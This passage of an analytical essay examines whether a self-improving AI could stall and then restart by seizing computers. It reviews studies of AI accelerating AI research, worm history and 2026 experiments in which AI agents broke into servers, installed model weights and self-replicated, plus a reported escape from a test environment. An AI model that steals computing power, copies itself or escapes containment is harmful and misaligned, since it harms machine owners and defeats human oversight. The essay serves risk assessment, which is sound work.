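Self-improvement could stall for several reasons. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which use computing power. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Researchers might learn little about large models from small experiments, or they might get better at extrapolating from them. Training a leading model can take three months or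 more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another unless developers keep improving the same model after its main training. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and there are no good data on which ones.

Training data might also run short. Chan and colleagues write that after 2028, Internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. However, AI research suits AI agents better than most fields do, because an agent can change some code, run it and quickly see whether the change helped. In biology, an agent would have to wait for physical experiments.

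The historical estimates also come from a time when people did most of the research and computing power was growing quickly. Most are slightly above 1, so a modest error could change the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the evidence inconclusive but argues that developers should prepare for explosive growth. It cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines matching human abilities. On balance, the estimates make an explosion a realistic possibility and count against any confident claim that returns must diminish too fast for one to happen.

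### AI research at AI companies in 2026

Unlike Yudkowsky's lone AI on a thousand processors, the AI agents that now help build their successors work in large data centres, directed by staff who decide which projects to pursue. Their work is much easier to observe than that of an AI editing itself in private, although companies keep many of the details secret.

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

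Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI as much as it can. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results bear on Benthall's argument because the models found large gains in speed by rewriting code. However, the models are given the goal and the measure of success in advance, and Anthropic says that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals.

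In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

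Outsiders were divided over such figures. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who described the big AI companies as joining a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that progress might or might not speed up and that he saw no cause for concern. Measurements of how much AI speeds up coding also varied widely. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it.

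Stronger evidence came in November 2026 from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an eleven-week investigation by outsiders with access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers studied the performance of released and unreleased models and data on staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

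The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check how METR arrived at the share due to AI. Still, METR had seen that evidence and had no product to promote, so its estimate is more credible than Anthropic's own polls.

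In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Progress comes from better algorithms and from larger training runs, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so labour alone has to speed up by the square of the gain, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this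 to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement between the two figures is encouraging, but Cotra's assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, and staff estimates have tended to be high.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project take METR's findings to mean that AI progress has become about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. They now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Several simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their full model,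 adjusted to fit the new speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. They could not firmly explain why the model had been so wrong in August, which is a reason to treat its new date with caution.

None of these findings measures b. In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate is g·S^(b−1), so it would rise over time only if b were above 1. But AI has also been taking over a larger share of the work at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Handing tasks to AI speeds up research even if b is below 1, but that source of growth ends once there are no more tasks to hand over. Cotra points out that the number of human researchers is growing at roughly its old rate while ideas get harder to find, so AI has to keep adding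 more just to maintain the doubled pace. If progress kept accelerating after AI had taken over nearly all the work, with the supply of computing power held steady, that would be strong evidence that b is above 1.

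## Whether more computing power would end the stall

Captured computers would let Yudkowsky's slow AI do more calculation with its existing methods, and how much it gains depends on how good those methods are. In "Hard Takeoff", he wrote that with a "stupid algorithm", a few orders of magnitude more computing power produces only a linear increase in performance. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore improves performance by the same small amount. A better algorithm gets much more out of the same hardware. Yudkowsky cited the human brain and chess as evidence.

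### Brains and chess

Humans have a brain three times as large as that of a standard primate of their size, and a prefrontal cortex (the front part of the brain, important for planning) six times as large. If returns to brain size were logarithmic, these increases would have added very little intelligence. Yudkowsky concluded that returns were not logarithmic as human intelligence evolved. He thought an AI's returns to added hardware would not be logarithmic either, provided it was at least as good at writing software for that hardware as natural selection is at producing adaptations.

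That condition makes the brain a poor match for the scenario. Natural selection rewired the brain while enlarging it, over about five million years, whereas the AI at first runs its old methods on its new machines. Yudkowsky called such biological comparisons "fraught" and thought that software improvements had almost certainly mattered far more than size. He suspected that better software made extra brain tissue worth having, which would make the human brain's size partly a result of the improvement.

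Yudkowsky also distinguished a bigger mind from a larger number of minds. A human has about four times the cranial volume of a chimpanzee, but four chimpanzees are no substitute for a human. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a similar objection to the standard economic model of research, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. An AI that put a separate copy of itself on each captured computer would add minds without making any of them bigger, so it might gain less than the brain comparison suggests.

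The chess argument began with Michael Vassar's comment that people seem to climb the chess rankings linearly with the time they spend studying. A search program usually needs exponentially more time to climb the same distance. Yudkowsky found this difference natural, because Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched the raw tree of possible moves, while Kasparov searched what Yudkowsky called the "compressed regularities" of the game.

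The contrast is real, but studying improves a player's methods, whereas a longer search only applies the methods a program already has. An AI that has just captured a million computers is closer to Deep Blue with a longer search, at least until it uses them to find better methods. Chess ratings are also logarithmic. Every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

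### Ten times the speed

Yudkowsky placed his AI somewhere between Deep Blue and a human. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make such an AI improve itself only ten times as fast, which he called "still quite a speedup". He gave no formula, but the simplest curve that fits his guess makes speed proportional to the fourth root of computing power, since ten is the fourth root of 10,000. The table applies that curve to the AI's fifty years of planned changes.

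| Gain in computing power | Gain in speed | Time to finish the list |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 2 times | 25 years |
| 5,000 times | 8.4 times | 5.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 10 times | 5 years |
| 6.25 million times | 50 times | 1 year |
| 46 trillion times | 2,600 times | 1 week |

Five years is fast for fifty years of work, but it isn't sudden. To finish within a year, an AI that started on a thousand processors would need more than six billion. The lower rows are also the least certain, because many different curves fit one pair of numbers. With 100 million times the computing power, the fourth root gives a hundredfold gain in speed, while a logarithmic curve through the same guess would give a 19-fold gain.

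The same assumption can go into the growth equation from the previous section:

dS/dt = g·C^(1/4)·S^b

C is the AI's computing power as a multiple of what it started with. Setting C to 10,000 has the same effect as multiplying g by ten. The AI then passes through the same levels of ability in a tenth of the time, and b does not change.

Suppose the AI begins by improving at 2 per cent a year and captures the computers after 50 years. With b = 1.5, it then explodes in five years instead of another 50. With b = 0.5, its next doubling takes about six years instead of 62, but each later doubling still takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. Extra hardware therefore speeds up an explosion that was already coming but cannot cause one.

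Recent models agree on this point, although they assume different returns to hardware. Ord's version of the research equation multiplies research speed by C^λ, where C is computing power, and leaves the exponent on the AI's own efficiency unchanged. Yudkowsky's guess amounts to a λ of 0.25. Epoch AI's *GATE* model uses 0.4. At that value, 10,000 times the computing power would make research about 40 times as fast, and the AI would finish its list in 15 months.

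Tadepalli separates two ways AI can speed up AI research. AIs can take over more of the research tasks, or they can get more done per unit of computing power on tasks they already do. If computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Neither condition includes the amount of computing power. Tadepalli's central estimates put both at or above the thresholds for an explosion, but the estimate for efficiency is only 7 per cent above. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability.

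In this model, more hardware may not even speed up research much. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, if AIs can do half of the research tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold. If AIs can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Yudkowsky's AI has no staff for the remaining tasks, so it would have to be able to do every task itself.

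### Criticality and the uranium pile

Yudkowsky thought that extra hardware could do more than speed up an AI's self-improvement. He wrote that a uranium pile runs the same process at any size, but adding uranium can turn a reaction that dies away into one that keeps growing. Similarly, 10,000 times as much computing power might take an AI from "subcritical to supercritical".

Yudkowsky (2008) had already used nuclear physics in this way in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before Fermi's reactor started up in Chicago. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI's intelligence might make a similar leap once its self-improvement became critical.

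A pile's size matters because neutrons near the surface may escape before they hit another uranium atom. If a pile doubles in width and keeps its shape, its volume grows eightfold but its surface area only fourfold, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. Fermi's team needed a very large pile to get the leakage low enough. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives its size as 330 tonnes of graphite and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium dioxide.

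The equation with C^(1/4) has nothing that corresponds to leakage. Any AI with a positive g keeps improving, however little hardware it has, so there is no threshold to cross. To behave like a pile, the AI must also lose ability at some rate d:

dS/dt = (g·C^(1/4) − d)·S

Suppose that on its original hardware, the AI gains 2 per cent a year (g = 0.02) and loses 5 per cent (d = 0.05), so it gets 3 per cent worse each year. With 10,000 times the computing power, its gains rise to 20 per cent a year while its losses stay at 5 per cent, so it improves by 15 per cent a year. Its gains begin to exceed its losses at about 39 times its original computing power.

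This shows that extra hardware can turn decline into growth without any change in the AI's methods. But Yudkowsky's AI is not declining, since he says it is "still improving itself". Also, an AI that grows by 15 per cent a year doubles every 4.6 years, which is far too slow for a hard takeoff.

He doesn't say what might cause the loss either. One possibility is that some changes to a program break older parts of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that algorithms may lose some of their value as companies train larger models, because a method that works well for a small model can work badly for a large one. That kind of loss would grow as the AI gained hardware.

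A chain of improvements is a better model of the flatlined AI. Suppose it starts with 100 changes, and each one leads on average to 0.9 more. It will make 1,000 changes in all and then stop, so it can improve for decades and still be subcritical. If extra hardware raised the average from 0.9 to 1.1, the chain would keep growing.

Yudkowsky expects such a rise because each improvement to the code would now run on 10,000 times as much computing power and so have more impact. But the average rises only if some improvements are worth more on a larger scale. A change that makes a program 10 per cent faster does so whether the program runs on one computer or a million, and it doesn't make the next change proportionally easier to find on a million computers than on one.

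There is good evidence that some improvements in AI training depend on scale. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who examined the sources of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how more computing power could end a stall. It sets an AI's capability equal to min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing power used to train it. Once A reaches T, the AI can keep inventing better algorithms, but they won't make it more capable until it gets more computing power. A stalled AI would therefore start improving again if it captured enough suitable hardware, and it might already have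 better algorithms ready to use.

This is probably the best case for criticality, though the AI would be closer to a hard limit than Yudkowsky's description allows. It may also result from how people have done AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers had more computing power every year, which gave them a reason to look for methods that suited large training runs. An AI with fixed hardware might look for methods that suit small ones.

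Yudkowsky became more careful with the comparison. In his 2013 paper on returns to cognitive reinvestment, he noted that uranium atoms are not intelligent, said he intended "no argument by analogy", and used the pile only as a simple process to start from.

### Using ability to get more hardware

Seizing computers once doesn't change b, the exponent in the growth equation, but continuing to gain hardware as the AI became more able would effectively raise it. Suppose the AI's computing power grows in proportion to S^c, where S is its ability. Under the fourth-root assumption, the exponent becomes b + c/4. An AI with b = 0.8 would slow down on fixed hardware. If its hardware doubled every time its ability doubled, c would be 1 and the exponent would be 1.05, so its growth would eventually explode.

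An AI that starts out improving by 2 per cent a year, with an exponent of 1.05, would need 1,000 years to reach the explosion. If every doubling of ability brought four times as much hardware (c = 2), the exponent would be 1.3 and the wait would be about 167 years. An initial haul of 10,000 times the computing power would cut that to 17 years. Growing hardware and a large initial haul reinforce each other, but with Yudkowsky's guess about returns to hardware they still don't produce a sudden takeoff from such a slow start.

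Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that stealing poorly defended computing resources might make sense for an AI, depending on its preferences, its capabilities and the society around it. He treated theft as another form of investment, noting that economists often analyse the returns on illegal investments. Unlike most investments, theft may run out of supply. Once the AI has taken all the poorly defended computers, it has to break into better defended ones or find money to rent or buy more.

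AI companies already use revenue from their products to buy more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which more capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which makes the AI more capable. In principle, this loop could sustain an acceleration without any improvement in algorithms. But they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. Most of the money AI companies spend also still comes from investors rather than customers.

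### Is there a hardware overhang?

Yudkowsky's case is stronger if a large amount of computing power is already available to an AI that can use it. Sotala argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that if somebody found an algorithm for general intelligence during such a hardware overhang, there could suddenly be enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AIs, possibly much faster than human thought. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term in much the same way. Sotala adds that these AIs might then design faster machines, though more slowly if they needed people to manufacture them.

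AI companies in 2026 show little sign of an overhang, since they use all the chips they can get about as fast as the chips arrive. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the computing power in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

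An overhang could still appear if somebody found a much better algorithm, because it would run on a far larger stock of chips than in 2008. So far, algorithms have improved fairly steadily. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to almost 7. If that rate and the growth in chips both continued, the world could do 10,000 times as much AI work at a given score in about four years. That gain would be as large as the one Yudkowsky imagined, but it would happen without an AI seizing computers and would be spread over years and many companies.

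An AI doesn't need an overhang to gain from stealing computing power, since it can use busy computers as well as idle ones. But the owner of a busy computer is more likely to notice that it has slowed down. Idle computers in homes and offices are the closest thing to a true overhang today, and they may not suit the work.

### Larger training runs and longer reasoning

Developers can spend extra computing power on training a bigger model, or on letting an existing model work for longer or in more copies. The returns to training are better known. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Across models, ten times as much training computing power goes with a score about 15 points higher. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, although better algorithms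 also contributed to that gap.

Yudkowsky associated a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in computing power with a stupid algorithm. Whether that is a poor return depends on how much each point adds to productivity. Studies had found no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain is real, each point added about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to add 15 per cent for AI progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or researchers. They think the true figure is below 9 per cent for this period but has been rising.

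The same numbers allow a rough check of Yudkowsky's guess. At 9 per cent a point, 10,000 times as much training computing power would raise research productivity about 180-fold. But in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported becoming only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If AI had raised researchers' productivity by that much over those 16 points, 10,000 times the computing power would raise it about 3.5- to 13-fold, a range that includes Yudkowsky's guess of tenfold. This calculation extrapolates the trend a long way, and it concerns people who use AI, not an AI working alone. The AI would also gain nothing until it had trained a new model, which takes today's companies months.

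Running the existing model for longer brings immediate gains, but they can end quickly. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It started six AI agents from a record of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026, and gave them large budgets to find improvements. It compared the results with human labour, which costs very roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed.

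GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, at first more cheaply than people did. After spending $3,000 or less, they ran out of ideas and their progress roughly levelled off. By then, a person with the same budget would have achieved as much. People kept finding improvements to the same program, so the agents had not reached the limit of what was possible.

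METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples easily, but finds few left on a second run. More computing power would do little for an AI in this position because it has run out of improvements it can find, whereas Yudkowsky's AI has fifty years of improvements planned. The two might look the same from outside, since both would be making almost no progress.

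METR (2026) argued that new models tend to make the most difference at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a bigger mind is worth more than many small ones. It also suggests that captured computers would help the AI much more if it could use them to train a better version of itself than if it could only run more copies.

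### Can researchers replace experiments?

People disagree about how far more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. If they cannot, a company full of AI researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power went into final training runs in 2024, with the rest going into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

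Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace staff with computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily make this substitution should respond by buying much more computing power per employee.

Whitfill and Wu measure how easily AI labour can replace computing power by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A σ of 2 would mean that when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power, companies use about 2 per cent more computing power per employee. If σ is above 1, plentiful AI labour can largely make up for a fixed supply of computing power, and an explosion is possible if the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply eventually holds research back.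 An explosion would then require each discovery to make it easier to increase knowledge by a given percentage. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. They then allowed for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments. In this version, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, and σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

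Which version is right cannot be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power at every company. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests a far higher ratio. An error that was constant over time would not affect their results, but a ratio that changed could, and the version with large experiments is especially sensitive to such changes. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but in one check, a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowered the basic model's σ to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

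Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive. The group proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of the model and calls this a critical limitation, so the 49 per cent figure does not account for a shortage of experiments.

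Captured computers would be more valuable to an AI that had stalled because it could not run enough experiments, although people usually raise this bottleneck as an objection to an intelligence explosion. In the version of Whitfill and Wu's model where σ is close to zero, the AI would still have to use the new computing power carefully. If it used 10,000 times as much for experiments and also trained models with 10,000 times as much, each experiment would need 10,000 times as much, and it could run no more of them than before. If it kept its models at their old size, it could run up to 10,000 times as many experiments, until it ran short of AI researchers to design them. It would then have to divide the captured machines between running experiments and running copies of itself.

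## Whether an AI could take over poorly defended computers

Yudkowsky thought his slowly self-improving AI might need only fairly low-grade reasoning to gain extra hardware by taking over poorly defended computers. By the time he wrote in 2008, programs that couldn't reason at all had already captured millions of computers.

### Worms before AI

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that reached about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. It spread through a few security weaknesses, including easily guessed passwords, and put so many copies of itself on each computer that many computers became unusable. Programmers at several universities worked out how it spread and circulated fixes within about two days.

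The Slammer worm of January 2003 was only 376 bytes long. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the 75,000 or so machines it could infect. Storm, which appeared in January 2007, spread mainly through e-mails that tricked people into opening an attachment. Its makers joined the captured computers into a botnet, a network controlled by one operator. Estimates of the botnet's size ranged from a few hundred thousand machines to 50 million. It shrank after Microsoft updated a free removal tool to target Storm, and the tool cleaned more than 250,000 computers in September 2007.

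The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, less than two weeks before "Hard Takeoff". It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in October, and by January 2009 it had infected about 9 million computers, many of whose owners had not installed the patch. That would have been more than enough machines for the 5,000-fold gain Yudkowsky imagined. A group of companies and researchers contained Conficker by blocking the web addresses it contacted for instructions, but it stayed on millions of machines for years.

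The programmers of these worms work out every attack beforehand. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that each worm exploits a fixed list of flaws, so computer owners can stop it by fixing those flaws. An AI that could reason about each machine might find another way in. Researchers first showed a worm doing this across a varied network in 2026.

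### Breaking in

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues). The researchers told AI models to break into a named server and install a working AI model on it. The server ran a web application with one planted flaw and no other defences. The attacking model had to identify the flaw, exploit it and find the login details that gave control of the server.

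The table gives results for three Claude models and four Qwen models. The Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download their weights, and the last number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took full control of the server | Installed a working model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
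| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4 could already break into this server every time in May 2025. News reports concentrated on the rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, but almost all the later progress was in installing the model, a step that is missing from Yudkowsky's account of the break-in.

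Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested a harder break-in task in June. They built a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, workstations and household-type devices, and planted at least one real-world weakness on each. Their worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models, and started with no knowledge of the network. Over 15 seven-day runs, it correctly identified an average of 31.3 weaknesses and gained administrator control of an average of 23.1 machines per run.

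The model was well behind the best of its time. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, it had picked the right weakness and a suitable method but wrote faulty code. In *Import AI 467* (Clark 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplies the success rates for the separate steps and gets about 37 per cent for a complete attack. The worm did better over a week because its copies kept returning to the difficult machines with new plans. This is close to Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI makes up for limited ability by being persistent.

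However, Yudkowsky's AI finds flaws by reading the code of operating systems and routers, whereas the models in these tests mostly had to recognise familiar kinds of mistake. Guan and colleagues came closer to his scenario by adding three machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts, but it did so by reading published descriptions of flaws that people had discovered.

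AI models can discover unknown flaws too. Air and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities on its own and escaped from a closed test environment. Mythos Preview was one of the most capable models when Anthropic announced it, so its results are poor evidence that low-grade reasoning is enough. Air and colleagues also cite work by the security company AISLE, in which small open-weight models with well-designed supporting software matched leading models on some security tasks. The gap between weak and strong models may be narrower than it looks, at least for parts of the job.

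### Installing a working copy

An ordinary worm has spread once a small program is running on the new machine. An AI must also copy its weights to the machine, or download them there, and set up software to run them on hardware that may be unfamiliar. In the Palisade test, the largest Qwen model's weights took up about 119 gigabytes. That model took control of the server in 30 of 47 runs but produced a working copy in only nine. Many runs failed when the agent handed the installation to a helper agent, which often didn't start or couldn't find the model's files.

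The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy themselves, because their weights stay on their companies' servers, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another AI, as does the 33 per cent for GPT-5.4, up from zero for GPT-5 seven months earlier. To copy itself, a rogue Opus would first have to steal its own weights. Yudkowsky's AI can presumably read its own files, so it is more like the Qwen models.

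The model kept making errors when it installed the software its copies needed, so Guan and colleagues wrote tools to do most of the installation. With these tools, the model launched a working copy of the worm on 88 per cent of the machines it had taken over, stepping in when the automatic installation failed.

Their worm is designed to run its language model on captured GPUs. It did not do so in the main experiment, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs and shared them among several simulated networks at once. They tested this step separately, and the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. Copies on the other 28 sent their prompts to a machine that had one, so the worm could spread through devices far too weak to run the model.

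Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, asked in October whether an AI could do without GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model nine types of hardware, and it got a language model running on eight of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies of themselves, the success rate for getting a language model running rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. Earlier worms could not learn from their failures in this way.

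Zhou and Freeman also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran, but took more than two seconds to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers set up the boxes themselves, according to a Chinese news article, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The experiment shows that such devices can together hold a fairly large model, but not whether an AI could set this up without help.

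### Spreading from machine to machine

To capture many computers, an AI's copies must be able to make more copies. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate skills that self-replication requires. None had all of these skills. The models were good at obtaining computing power from commercial suppliers but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access.

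Air and colleagues went further with Qwen3.6-27B, starting it on a machine in Canada with one instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, and the researchers ended it while the last copy was still working. This was a single demonstration. In repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first server to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third.

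The worm built by Guan and colleagues spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62 per cent, and produced up to seven generations of copies. It spread at a roughly constant rate at first, then slowed as only the difficult machines remained.

Zhou and Freeman used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was too big for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed an 8-billion-parameter model on the devices, which is well short of self-replication. Shutting down the server would probably have ended the spread, because models that small could do many of the steps but not combine them.

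Yudkowsky imagined a 5,000-fold gain in five minutes. That takes about 12 doublings, which Slammer could have done in under two minutes at its early pace. A worm that carries an AI model is much more adaptable but spreads much more slowly. In the Palisade test, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so a 5,000-fold increase would take 6 to 12 hours even if every attempt succeeded. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm built on small models to double only every few days. At three days per doubling, the same increase would take more than five weeks.

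### Were the tests too easy?

Security experts criticized these experiments. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, who compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, complained that anyone could get into Anthropic's devices without a password, and thought the experiment "was engineered to succeed".

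The researchers mostly accept the facts behind this objection. Air and colleagues write that real web applications rarely store login details where their test servers did, and usually have several layers of defence. Guan and colleagues installed no antivirus or active monitoring, and every machine on their network could be broken into. Zhou and Freeman call their result an upper bound. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) notes that they also state, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

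The objection weakens claims about well-run companies, but Yudkowsky wrote only about poorly defended computers. There are many of these. At its peak, a botnet called Kimwolf included more than two million devices, most of them cheap television boxes and routers, according to 华尔街见闻. An AI would still have to find such devices among well-defended machines, and none of the three studies tested this at scale. Air and colleagues think finding exposed servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

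Kurtzer also objected that the researchers told the models to spread, and Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* makes the same point about Palisade. Air and colleagues reply that they measured whether a model can replicate, not whether it would try. This is a fair answer for premise 2, because Yudkowsky's AI already seeks more hardware and the premise is only about whether it could succeed.

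The software that testers supplied is a more serious problem. According to Kurtzer, Anthropic's testing program launched the AI agents. The 88 per cent that Guan and colleagues report also depends on tools they provided. They answer that no tool works on every system, so the model still has to deal with whatever goes wrong. In the Palisade test, Opus 4.6 had little more than a command line and still succeeded in 81 per cent of runs. A capable AI could perhaps write such tools once and pass them on to every copy, but a weak one might never manage to write them.

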